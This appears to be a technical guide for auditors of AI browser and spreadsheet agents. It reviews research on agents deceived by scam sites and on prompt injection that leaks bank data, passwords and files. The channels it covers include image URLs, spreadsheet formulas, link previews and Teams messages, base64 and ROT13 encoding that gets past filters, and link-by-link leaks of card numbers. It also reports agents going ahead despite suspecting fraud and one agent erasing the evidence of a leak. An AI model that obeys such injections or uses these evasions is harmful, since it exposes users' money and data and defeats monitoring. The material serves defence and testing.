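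The six models were deceived in between 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of episodes on scam sites. All six completed at least 94% of the legitimate tasks, so the models with lower rates weren't simply refusing to act.

Agents went ahead in 28% of episodes where the site asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those where it asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Only the second figure directly measures leaks, since a payment from a saved balance needn't reveal a card number. An agent that rarely leaks data may still send money to a fraudulent site.

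Of the 363 sites, 186 deceived none of the models and 13 deceived all six. The fifth of sites that deceived models most often accounted for 67% of the episodes in which a model was deceived. These sites tended to look like ordinary shops or services asking for an ordinary payment. Deception was also more common on sites with a plausible domain under their own brand.

The reconstructions may be easier to recognise than real scams. For about half of the sites, the saved pages lacked the visible sign of fraud, so the researchers added it based on the known scam. On a real site, the first sign may be that the goods never arrive. Some fake trust signals also appear only on the scam sites. Removing fabricated reviews, seals and team pages increased deception by 5 points, though this result was statistically inconclusive.

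### Why the rates cannot be compared

The same model can look safe in one of these studies and dangerous in another. GPT-5.6 Luna leaked data in 83.3% of CredLeakBench's directed phishing cases with no guidance, but ScamWorld's credential-phishing sites deceived it in only 6% of episodes. Results also vary widely within CredLeakBench, where GPT-5-mini leaked data in 71.9% of the directed cases with no guidance and 19.8% of the corresponding inbox cases.

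One reason is the user's request, since an instruction to sign in at a particular link gives the agent strong grounds to enter a password, while a request to sort mail doesn't. Another is that CredLeakBench often leaves the address as the only sign of deception, whereas ScamWorld requires a visible sign of fraud on the page.

The researchers also count different events. Roy and colleagues count critical personal data reaching an attacker, Ahmed and colleagues include a password sent to the right host without encryption, and Wu and colleagues include fraudulent payments. Even with the same definitions, a different mix of easy and hard sites would change the average.

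Comparisons within one study are therefore more useful for choosing a model than comparisons between studies. The rates don't estimate how often an agent will leak data in ordinary use, because each test starts with a hostile page or message already in the agent's path.

### The effects and costs of warnings

A developer can add a warning to the agent's instructions without changing any other software. Roy and colleagues tested three increasingly detailed versions: a one-line privacy reminder, a phishing checklist, and an instruction to stop before submitting anything and consider whether the site is safe. The table shows the share of sessions on hostile sites in which the agent leaked critical data.

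| Model | No guidance | Privacy reminder | Phishing checklist | Reflection before submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.5% | 36.4% | 19.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.0% | 47.7% | 38.9% | 36.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.3% | 83.8% | 81.4% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 81.8% | 68.5% | 60.7% |
| All four | 72.7% | 62.4% | 51.9% | 49.4% |

Haiku 4.5 did best with the checklist, while none of the prompts had much effect on Llama 4 Scout. The researchers had decided before the experiment that a prompt would have to cut the combined leak rate by 30 percentage points to count as sufficient. The largest reduction was 23.3 points. That threshold is a matter of judgement, but even the best combination of model and prompt leaked critical data in almost one session in five.

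Wu and colleagues got a much stronger effect by adding one sentence to the user's request that warned the agent about scam sites and asked it to check a site before paying or giving out information. Across Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, the deception rate fell by 24 percentage points overall, and from 34% to 2% on payment tasks. Telling the same models that their payments were real and irreversible changed the rate by only 1 point.

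The warning may have worked better here because ScamWorld always displays a sign of fraud that an attentive agent can find. The models are also newer, and the warning mentions scams specifically, while Roy and colleagues' shortest prompt was a privacy reminder. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered.

The warning reduced completion on legitimate sites by 3 percentage points. With it, the three models completed 154 of 159 legitimate tasks, and Qwen accounted for four of the five failures. Even this small drop could matter, because most shops are honest. Suppose that one task in 1,000 leads to a scam site. Over 100,000 tasks, the warning would prevent about 24 successful scams and stop about 3,000 legitimate tasks. A user might still accept this, since an interrupted purchase is usually much less harmful than a theft. The estimate is rough because it depends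 on only 53 legitimate sites.

Asking an agent to be cautious can make it refuse far more legitimate requests when it has no reliable way to check a site. In CredLeakBench's directed setting, cautious wording from the user cut GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 59.9% to 9.4%, but raised its false-refusal rate from 0% to 46.9%. Supplying the official domain achieved most of the reduction with far fewer refusals. A developer who knows which services the agent will use should therefore give it their addresses before adding more warnings.

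1Password, which makes a password manager, reports that a 1,200-word security guide cut critical failures in its own benchmark from 65 to 2. The result is promising, but it comes from a vendor, and the failure count doesn't measure how many legitimate tasks the guide would block.

### Agents that recognise a scam and continue

Wu and colleagues also asked the six models whether each site was legitimate or a scam. The models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. They wrongly called a legitimate site a scam in 0% to 9% of cases, depending on the model. During tasks, however, they stopped and reported a problem in only 75% of episodes. Jason Meller of 1Password describes the same gap in Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, saying that every frontier model can identify a phishing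 page when asked.

This shows that the models could recognise the fraud, but not that they did so while shopping. An agent that is asked directly knows the site might be a scam, and can look around without a purchase to finish. During tasks, agents rarely investigated, visiting an About, terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of the 492 episodes in which they were deceived. They typically took the final action two steps after the sign of fraud appeared.

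In 220 of the 492 episodes where the agent was deceived (45%), it mentioned a specific risk before taking the final action. Agents that continued despite a concern most often cited the user's request. For example, some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees. On 105 tasks, different models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

Scammer4U, by Roy and colleagues, reports that in sessions with the reflection prompt, agents submitted critical data 35.9% of the time when they voiced suspicion of the site and 66.1% of the time when they did not. If the overall rate of 49.4% combines these two groups, agents voiced suspicion in about 55% of all these sessions and in about 40% of those that leaked data.

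Agents leaked data less often in sessions where they had voiced suspicion, by 30.2 percentage points. That difference is encouraging, although the project's website presents it as the headline failure. The failure is that agents still leaked data in more than a third of the sessions where they had voiced suspicion.

The difference doesn't show that voicing suspicion prevents leaks, because a crude fake might make an agent more likely both to comment and to stop, even if the comment has no effect on the decision. The difference appears in all four models, so it doesn't come only from careful models commenting more, but differences between the sites could still explain it. The 35.9% may also include sessions in which the agent voiced suspicion after leaking the data, as Llama 4 Scout did when it wrote that it strongly suspected a scam after submitting a social security number and card details.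 If so, the figure overstates how often agents went ahead despite their suspicion.

An experiment could address this by randomly assigning whether the agent must assess the site before acting, with the same site and task in both conditions. The reflection prompt comes close to this, and it reduced leaks. But it also includes an instruction to pause and consider safety, so the reduction can't be attributed solely to the agent stating its suspicion.

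Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, suggest that agents may assess a task at the start and then rarely reconsider it. Their tests of agents that operate a whole desktop computer included 64 tasks in which an ordinary request leads to credential phishing. Claude Opus 4.5 took a harmful action in at least one of three runs on 57.8% of these tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 75.0%. Across the wider benchmark, when the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step.

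Wu and colleagues found no clear sign that fraud is especially dangerous when it becomes visible only at checkout, as that explanation would predict. The odds of deception were about the same as when the first sign of fraud appeared earlier, although the estimate was imprecise. Their agents did often stop early, and about half of the successful detections happened before the decisive evidence was on screen.

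An agent's stated suspicion is also a poor trigger for a safety control because it may never appear in the messages that other software can read. In ScamWorld, there were 220 episodes in which the agent was deceived, expressed a concern late, and gave a written response at the final action. In 164 of them, the concern appeared only in the model's reasoning, so a monitor that read its responses would have missed it. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend intercepting the submission with a check outside the model's control.

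## Finding where data crosses from one website to another

Checking the recipient's address is not enough to tell whether a submission is safe. An online shop may be allowed to receive the user's card number but not their bank balance, so a control also needs to know which site each piece of data came from. Browsers already use the same-origin policy to restrict scripts on one site from reading data on another, but an agent can carry data between sites without using a script.

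### An origin check on three pages

The same-origin policy lets a script on one page read another page's data only if the two pages have the same scheme, host and port. Suppose the user's bank displays the balance on a page whose origin is (https, bank.example, 443). The table shows what happens when scripts on three other pages try to read the balance.

| Page running the script | Scheme | Host | Port | Access to the balance |
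|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's payments page | https | bank.example | 443 | Allowed |
| The bank's site without encryption | http | bank.example | 80 | Refused |
| A kettle shop's order form | https | kettles.example | 443 | Refused |

The policy has never stopped people from copying their own data, though. A user can read the balance on the bank's page and type it into the shop's form, and the browser allows this because the user chose to do it. An agent moves data the same way, even when the user hasn't chosen to share it.

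The kettle agent could leak the balance like this:

1. The user asks whether the account can cover a £60 kettle. The agent opens the bank page, and the harness puts the balance in the context.
2. The agent moves to a shop. The bank page is gone from the screen, but its text is still in the context.
3. The shop's order form has a field for the buyer's available balance, and the attacker's text presents this as a normal part of ordering.
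4. The agent types the balance into the field and submits the form.

The browser treats the typing as the user's own input. No script requested the bank's data, so there was no request for the browser to block. Once the balance is in the field, it is part of the shop's page, and the shop's scripts can read it without breaking the policy.

### A map of zones and crossings

In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* set out a way to map these movements, based on the security company's own attacks on several browser agents. It divides the system into four trust zones:

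- the chat context, which includes the conversation and the agent's local state
- third-party servers, such as those of the company that runs the model
- browsing origins, with each website the user visits forming a separate zone
- the external network, which includes attackers' websites and documents.

Every tool that the agent can call moves data between zones. Trail of Bits sorts the unwanted movements into four classes.

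| Class | Movement | Example with the kettle agent |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted content enters the chat context | The agent reads the attacker's text on the order form |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a website enters the chat context | The agent reads the bank balance |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat context changes the user's state on a website | The agent signs the user in to an account the attacker chose |
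| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat context leaves in an outside request | The agent submits the balance to the shop |

The leak in the kettle example combines INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT, which closely match Willison's three conditions for data theft. Trail of Bits' version has the advantage of letting an auditor go through an agent's tools one by one and mark which movements each allows. For example, a tool that fetches web pages can bring in hostile text and private data, and can send data out in the address it requests.

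An agent could leak data from a bank page even when the user's task doesn't involve the bank. In one demonstration, the user asked for a summary of a page that contained hostile instructions. The agent loaded a second site where the user was signed in, found the user's name there and sent it out. This worked because the browser attached the user's cookies, the small files that keep people signed in, to the agent's requests. Trail of Bits compares the attack to cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site under the user's login. The demonstration took only a name, but the agent could have read any page that opens with the same cookies, which could include one showing a bank balance.

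The financial risk of REV_CTX_IN is less obvious. Trail of Bits built a page that made the agent open a login link, like those sites send by email, that silently signed the user in to an account the attacker controlled. A user who mistook this account for their own and saved a card or uploaded an invoice there would be giving it to the attacker, even though the agent never handled the data.

The third-party zone matters even without an attacker. If another company runs the model, everything the agent reads on the bank page goes to that company's servers. Whether this is a leak depends on whether the user or the data's owner agreed to it. An employer may need to settle that question before staff use an agent on company accounts.

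Trail of Bits doesn't name the products it attacked, because their makers declined coordinated disclosure. So readers can't tell which browsers had these flaws or whether anyone has fixed them.

The company recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents by keeping a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat. The agent could send requests only to the first origin on the list, and once a second was added it could send none, because nobody could tell which site had influenced the model. An agent that had read the bank page and one shop's page could not place the order. SOPGuard, a defence by Wang and colleagues, instead tracks the origin of each piece of data and asks the user before data moves from one origin to another.

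### How often agents carry bank data across

Wang and colleagues measured such transfers with SOPBench, a benchmark they published in June 2026. The benchmark has ten kinds of source page: shopping, banking, airlines, email, calendars, messages, recruitment, documents, insurance and pharmacies. The five kinds of sink are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are imitations filled with invented data, so the agents posted nothing to the real services.

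Each run consists of two ordinary requests. The user first asks the agent to do something on the source page that involves private data. The user then takes the agent to the sink, where the attacker has placed instructions to disclose the data, and asks for something harmless, such as a reply to a post. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted. Partial or reworded disclosures don't count, so the violation rates may understate how often agents leak data.

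The researchers tested five systems. BrowserOS is an open-source browser with a built-in agent, while VisualWebArena and SeeAct are older research systems. Comet and Atlas are closed commercial products. The table gives results for some browser-model pairs when the source was a bank page.

| Browser and model | Attack text | X | Discord | GitHub | Reddit | Google Forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
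| BrowserOS, GPT-5.4 | Hand-written | 70% | 41% | 78% | 27% | 100% |
| BrowserOS, GPT-5.4 | Optimised | 73% | 50% | 88% | 65% | 100% |
| SeeAct, GPT-5.4 | Hand-written | 100% | 100% | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| SeeAct, GPT-5.4 | Optimised | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 97% |
| Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hand-written | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hand-written | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
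| Atlas, GPT-5.5 | Hand-written | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With hand-written attacks, BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 leaked bank data in 27% to 100% of runs, depending on the sink. Google Forms had the highest rate. The attacker controls the whole form, and the user has asked the agent to fill it in, so the agent may treat a request for bank details as another question to answer. This explanation is a guess, because the benchmark doesn't test it separately and SeeAct doesn't show the same pattern.

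The choice of model had no consistent effect either. Switching BrowserOS to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini raised the rate on Reddit from 27% to 60% but lowered it on Google Forms from 100% to 72%. BrowserOS's system prompt also warns the agent about prompt injection, but the warning wasn't enough.

For the hand-written attacks, the researchers wrote text that looked natural on each kind of page. For the optimised attacks, one language model proposed versions of the text, the agent carried out the whole two-site task with each version, and another model scored the results and diagnosed the failures. The best versions became the starting point for the next round. This raised the rate for BrowserOS on Reddit from 27% to 65%, but with VisualWebArena and OpenAI's o3, the rate for bank data going to GitHub fell from 100% to 88%.

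Optimised attacks need many trial runs, and the researchers had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand. They therefore tested these two closed products only with hand-written attacks, and ran each combination of source and sink three times, compared with 100 times for the open-source systems. A patient attacker might succeed more often than these products' results suggest.

Three runs give only a very rough estimate of how often a single combination leaks data. If two of the three runs leak, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 9% to 99%. Across the five sinks, Atlas leaked data in 9 of 15 runs, and the two Comet rows show leaks in 10 and 9 of 15, which is far too close to rank them. The Google Forms results are more reliable because they cover all ten kinds of source. Comet and Atlas together leaked data to these forms in 116 of 120 runs.

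On saved copies of real pages, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked email, insurance and airline data in 40% to 98% of runs, so the high rates don't seem to result from using imitation pages. The larger limitation is that every attack run starts with private data already in the context and then sends the agent to a hostile page. The benchmark doesn't estimate how often users end up in that situation.

### Copying from a frame without an attacker

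SOPBench also tests the attacker-free case mentioned earlier, in which the user asks for a written summary of a page that embeds another site in a frame. BrowserOS copied private data out of the frame in 100% of runs, with all three models and every pair of pages tested. The data came from email, insurance and airline pages. The test didn't include a bank page or the commercial browsers.

Wang and colleagues observed no leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained hostile text. Having private data in the context was therefore not enough to make these agents disclose it on the next site. In the frame test, the agent received both sites as one page and the user asked for a summary of all of it, so the request itself covered the private data.

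A frame often looks like part of the page around it, so a user who asks for that summary may not know that the frame's contents belong to another site. In that case, the user hasn't authorised the transfer. An injection detector wouldn't catch it, because it involves no injection.

A malicious website is unlikely to obtain bank data by embedding the bank's page in a frame. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) point out that embedded frames on the modern web generally contain no secrets, because sites can refuse to appear in frames and browsers restrict the cookies that frames receive. They are more concerned about a hostile advertisement in a frame on a page that displays private data. The user has opened and signed in to the outer page directly, so those restrictions don't hide its contents.

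### What seven browser agents could reach

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven products in January and February 2026. They built simple pages on two domains and filled them with facts such as which animals a fictional Alice likes. They then asked each agent questions it could answer only by reading particular parts of a page or tab. They also tested whether the agents would type into pages and read what the user had typed. Atlas has two rows in the table because its Agent Mode gave the agent more power.

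| Product | Reads frames from another origin | Reads tabs from another origin | Types into pages | Reads hidden passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | After switching mode | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
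| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that a user had typed, even though the password field displayed them as dots. An attacker who controls either agent might therefore get a banking password that the user has typed but not yet submitted.

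The study found routes around the same-origin policy in Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. All four could read a frame from another origin and write on the page, which gave them both a source and a sink. Copilot could read other tabs freely but couldn't type what it found into a website.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated theft only in Atlas, where they made an outer page steal data from a frame, and then made a frame steal data from the page around it. They showed that the other three agents had the necessary access but found no injection that worked, though they didn't try hard to find one. In their basic test, the user asked the agent to do whatever the page instructed, which Atlas did and the other three refused to do. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack.

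SOPBench partly fills this gap for Comet. Its hand-written injections made Comet move data between sites, although through the context instead of a frame. SC Media reports that at the Black Hat security conference in August, the security company Zenity used text injected into calendar invitations, emails and social media posts to control several browser agents. Comet leaked all the passwords in a user's 1Password account, and Claude's extension waited for codes to arrive by email and used them to sign in to accounts. Zenity found Chrome with Gemini the hardest to exploit, but still made it delete a user's rented servers. These were stage demonstrations without success rates, so they show that the attacks are possible but not how often they work.

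A "No" in the table can mean either that the harness doesn't give the model a frame's contents or that the model refuses to use them. Firefox's agent received only the outer page's text, in a prompt that the browser generated when the user clicked a button, so no injected text could make it read a frame. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included frame contents in early tests and later stopped, which suggests that its restriction came from the model's training. Roesner and Kohlbrenner often couldn't tell which explanation applied. An auditor with access to the code should check, because injected text may overcome a model's refusal but can't give it data that the harness never supplies.

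Firefox's design limits what it can do. According to the University of Washington, it was both the least risky and the most limited product in the study. It could summarise a page about kettles but not buy a kettle.

### Data that crosses through memory

Some products also keep past conversations, so data can cross between sites long after the user has closed both. Near the end of their experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it listed seven from earlier conversations and pages. The same function could bring details of a bank statement into a later conversation on an unrelated site, though the researchers didn't test this with financial data.

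False information can cross in the other direction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the hypothetical example of a phishing page that lists a false telephone number for the user's bank. The agent might recognise the page as fraudulent at the time, but later forget where the number came from and give it to the user when they ask for the bank's number. The researchers did see ChatGPT confuse the contents of different tabs when they asked it to combine them from memory. Clearing the browser's cookies wouldn't remove the false number, so an auditor should check how users can inspect and delete what the agent has stored.

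### Older web attacks that work on agents

Most of the crossings so far begin with an injected instruction. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* (Datta, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the focus on injected instructions has led researchers to neglect older web attacks designed to trick people. The agent can't tell a step in the user's task from a step in the attack, and the paper describes it as a confused deputy, meaning a program that an outsider tricks into misusing the authority someone else gave it.

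The paper lists 20 attacks, including both traditional web threats and threats specific to language models, and implements 18 of them. Ten web threats reappeared, often in a more harmful form, once page content could influence the agent. A test of 14 attacks on four models from several vendors reproduced them, so switching models probably won't solve the problem by itself. These figures count types of attack and don't measure how often any of them succeeds.

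Several groups have now tested agents on fake shops and login pages, so these attacks are less neglected than they were. But a tester who checks for data crossing between sites using only injected instructions may still miss a plain request to continue on another site. Such a request can lead the agent to carry the user's data there as part of the task.

### Which of the tested products still exist

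OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025, announced its retirement on 9 July 2026 and scheduled it to stop working on 9 August, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. Those dates give Atlas a lifespan of less than ten months, although SC Media reports 20 months.

Comet, Chrome with Gemini, Edge with Copilot and Claude's Chrome extension were still in use when Zenity presented its tests in August. Atlas is the only product in the Washington study known to have been withdrawn. The others have probably changed since the winter tests. Chrome's agent became able to type into pages while Roesner and Kohlbrenner were running their experiments, and SC Media reports that Google has patched every flaw Zenity found.

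OpenAI has moved Atlas's functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The app's browser supports several tabs and account logins, and Android Authority reports that it also has a password manager and autofill. The Atlas results don't show whether this browser keeps data from different sites apart. A buyer would need to repeat the tests on it, starting with whether the agent can read frames, other tabs and filled-in passwords.

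## Finding the outbound channels besides web forms

An agent can leak data without typing anything into a page, by putting the data in a web address. When software loads that address, it sends the whole address to a server, including the data. Chat windows, spreadsheets and messaging apps often load addresses without a click, so an auditor who checks only forms and comment boxes will miss these channels.

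### Data inside a web address

A web address names a server and a page on it, and may end with extra values, such as the words someone typed into a search box. The server receives the page name and the values with the request, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses requested. Encryption doesn't help, because it hides these details only on the way to the server, which here belongs to the attacker.

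Suppose a review on the kettle shop's page gets the agent to display a picture from the attacker's server, with the user's bank balance at the end of the picture's address. When the software requests the picture, the server logs the address, including the balance. The balance leaks even if the server doesn't send back a picture.

The user may see nothing unusual when an agent leaks data. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that automatically previewed any page the user asked it to summarise, with hostile instructions hidden in parts of the page such as its title and description. Over 480 runs, the agent sent out private data with a probability of about 0.89, and checks that read only its final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The test used one small open model and placed the private data directly in its context, so the 0.89 is weak evidence of how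 often commercial agents would leak data. But any agent can send a request and then write a harmless answer, so a monitor has to watch the requests as well.

### An inventory to check

The table lists the channels an auditor should look for in an agent and in the software that displays its output.

| Channel | What sends the data | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Links the agent opens | The agent's request for the page | Whether the model can open addresses it composed or found on a stranger's page |
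| Links shown to the user | The user's click | Whether the user can see the full address first |
| Images in the agent's answers | The chat window, when it displays the answer | Which servers it may load images from |
| Link previews | The messaging app, when a message arrives | Whether previews are on for the agent's messages |
| Spreadsheet formulas | The spreadsheet, when it calculates the cell | Whether the agent can insert formulas that contact other servers |
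| Scripts | The script itself | What the script can read, and whether it can reach the internet |
| Emails and chat messages | The app that displays the message | Whether it loads remote images, even in messages to the user |
| Connected tools | The tool's upload, search or other request | Whose account receives the data |

PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* lists IMAGE, WEBSERVICE, IMPORTDATA, IMPORTXML and HYPERLINK as formulas to look for. HYPERLINK contacts a server only when someone clicks the link, while the others do so without a click. Excel and Google Sheets can also run scripts under the user's identity.

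Link previews can leak data without the user clicking anything. When an agent sends a link through a messaging app, the app may fetch the page to show a preview, which sends any data in the address to the site. PromptArmor found that the AI agent OpenClaw was vulnerable to this by default when people used it through Telegram. In a post about Slack, Willison (2024) cites security researcher Johann Rehberger's advice that apps can turn off previews for the messages they post.

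### Formulas that send out a financial model

PromptArmor has published demonstrations of three attacks on agents that edit spreadsheets. It doesn't claim that anyone has used them to steal a real company's data. PromptArmor sells monitoring of the AI products that companies buy, so it benefits when those products look risky.

The simplest was against Sheets AI, a spreadsheet agent made by Ramp, a financial software company. PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes the following steps:

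1. The user opens a workbook that contains a confidential financial model.
2. The user imports industry growth figures from an outside source into a second tab. That tab also contains injected instructions in white text on a white background.
3. The user asks the agent to compare the company with its industry, so the agent reads both tabs.
4. The agent inserts an IMAGE formula whose address names the attacker's server and ends with figures from the financial model.
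5. The spreadsheet tries to load the image, and the figures reach the attacker.

Ramp's agent could insert the formula without the user's approval. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026 and followed up twice before Ramp acknowledged the report on 14 March. Ramp blamed the delay on a change of disclosure programme. On 16 March it told PromptArmor that it had resolved the issue that day, but the statement PromptArmor quotes doesn't explain how.

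In the November 2025 test described in PromptArmor's *CellShock*, Anthropic's Claude for Excel asked the user for approval to "Add visualization" without showing the formula or the attacker's address. Excel has its own warnings about outside connections, but they didn't appear because the user had created the workbook on their own computer. PromptArmor lists four other situations in which Excel doesn't show these warnings, such as when the user has marked the file or its location as trusted.

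In some runs, Claude also removed the evidence. It looked at the cell before the image had loaded, mistook the blank for an error and replaced the formula with an ordinary chart. The data had already been sent, and an investigator would need a log of the agent's edits or of network requests to find out what had happened.

Anthropic responded by adding a warning that shows the full formula whenever a formula could contact another server. When PromptArmor retested the product on 24 November, the warning didn't always appear, and it didn't display certain invisible characters that could hold stolen data. Claude Opus 4.5, the new default model, resisted injections much better, but the attack still worked on Sonnet 4.5, which remained available to users.

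Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in *Is Claude for Excel Safe?*, advises people to use the product only with trusted spreadsheets. That would prevent this attack, but it would also stop finance teams from using the product to compare their own figures with someone else's, which is a common task.

### A script that took 12 workbooks

The third attack, described in PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, took much more data because the agent ran a script. It began the same way, with hidden text in an imported sheet and a request to combine that sheet with a financial model. This time the hidden text made ChatGPT run the attacker's script, which had the permissions the user had given the extension.

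A formula can send only the data that the AI model writes into it, but the script, once started, could keep reading and sending files regardless of the model's choices. It sent out the financial model, found a link to a budget workbook inside it, sent that workbook too, and continued until it had taken 12 workbooks.

The user had switched off automatic edits, which should have made the extension ask for approval, but the script ran anyway. The stop button in the sidebar didn't interrupt it. A builder should test whether approval settings and stop buttons also apply to the programs an agent starts.

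PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI on 8 May 2026 and published it on 27 May. It says it received only an automated reply, and it reports no fix. Ramp's and Anthropic's product changes support PromptArmor's account of the first two flaws, but OpenAI has not confirmed the third. Companies that don't want to wait for a fix can turn off the extension in their ChatGPT workspace settings.

### Messages the user sends to themselves

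PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found another route in Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with a company's Microsoft files, email and Teams chats. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams, but PromptArmor found that it did not ask when the recipient was the user. These messages can still leak data because an app can contact an outside server when it displays them.

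In the demonstration, the user had installed a skill (a file of instructions for the agent) in which five of the 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent collected download links for recent files and put them inside image addresses in a Teams message to the user. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which gave the attacker the links. Anyone with a link could download the file without signing in.

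The message didn't need to contain any financial figures. A filter searching it for card numbers would find none, even if the attacker could use its links to download a spreadsheet full of them. An outbound filter therefore also has to treat download links and login tokens as sensitive data.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, but five trials are too few to rule out a true success rate as low as about 48%. It also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, which found more documents to leak than the automatic model setting did. PromptArmor considers this a design risk rather than a specific bug, and its report includes no response from Microsoft. An administrator can block downloads from the file store, but users then have to work in the browser and can't open the files in apps such as Excel.

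### Encoding gets past content filters

One defence is to search everything the agent sends for card numbers and other secrets. This catches a number sent unchanged, but an attacker can ask the agent to send the data in another form.

*Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* (Gispan, October 2025) describes CometJacking, an attack that Gispan and colleagues at LayerX developed. The user clicks a link that opens Comet, and the link's address contains the attacker's instructions. The assistant then searches its memory and connected accounts for private data. Perplexity had a check that stopped the assistant from sending such data directly, but the data passed the check when the instructions also asked for it in base64. This standard encoding rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and anyone can reverse it without a key.

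LayerX says it used the method to take emails and calendar invitations. It reported the attack to Perplexity on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it couldn't identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable".

A filter can decode base64 before it searches, but it would also have to decode every other encoding the model can produce. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested such a filter with an invented secret and tools that only recorded what the agent tried to send. ROT13, which the filter wasn't built to recognise, got past it every time. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet. It leaves digits unchanged, so it wouldn't hide a card number, but the model could reliably produce five of the six encodings they tried.

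An attacker can also split the data across several requests. When Lan and colleagues made their agent do this with a secret, their measure of leakage in a single request fell by 73%, and the requests got past simple filters. To catch this, a filter would have to remember earlier requests and recognise that the pieces belong together.

### Twelve links for a card number

Willison (2026) explains that Anthropic's page-fetching tool for Claude could open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that came from its search tool. An injected instruction to add private data to an address would therefore fail, even if the model followed it. However, an agent can leak a number without putting any part of it in an address.

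Ayush Paul, who found the gap in this rule, noticed that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. He built a site that asked the agent to identify its user by choosing links one letter at a time. Each address was already on the page, but the sequence of choices spelled out the answer. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed the hostile page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking it would probably have seen nothing wrong.

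*ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes a similar attack on ChatGPT. At the time, ChatGPT could open web addresses but not alter them, so Radware supplied one ready-made address for each letter and digit. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

The number of choices an attacker needs is easy to work out. A choice among *N* equally likely options carries log₂ *N* bits of information:

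- A 16-digit number has 10¹⁶ possible values, so it carries log₂ 10¹⁶ ≈ 53.2 bits.
- One choice among 26 links carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.
- Dividing 53.2 by 4.7 gives 11.3, so 12 choices are enough.

Counting the combinations confirms this. Eleven choices give 26¹¹, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, different sequences, which is fewer than the 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit values. Twelve give about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, which is enough.

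To send the number in twelve choices, the agent would have to convert it to base 26, and it might make a mistake. An attacker can avoid the arithmetic by offering ten links, one for each digit, and having the agent make 16 choices. With 1,000 links, each choice carries three digits, so six choices are enough.

Shorter secrets take fewer choices to leak. An agent can leak a six-digit login code by choosing five times among 26 links, and a single choice between two links can reveal whether the user's balance is above £1,000. Limiting how many links the agent may follow would therefore protect a card number better than a login code or this fact about the balance.

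A filter that looks for card numbers can't detect this, because each address could belong to an ordinary page and was written before the attacker knew the number. The filter still helps against accidents and crude attacks, but an auditor shouldn't accept a clean filter log as evidence that no card number has left. Keeping the number out of the agent's context is more reliable.

### OpenAI's check on addresses

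In explaining how it handles links, OpenAI argues that a list of trusted sites is not enough, because many reputable sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, which may teach people to click through them.

OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address was already public. Its crawler, a program that records public web pages, has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has already recorded is unlikely to contain a particular user's secret. The agent can load such an address automatically. If the crawler hasn't recorded the address, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation.

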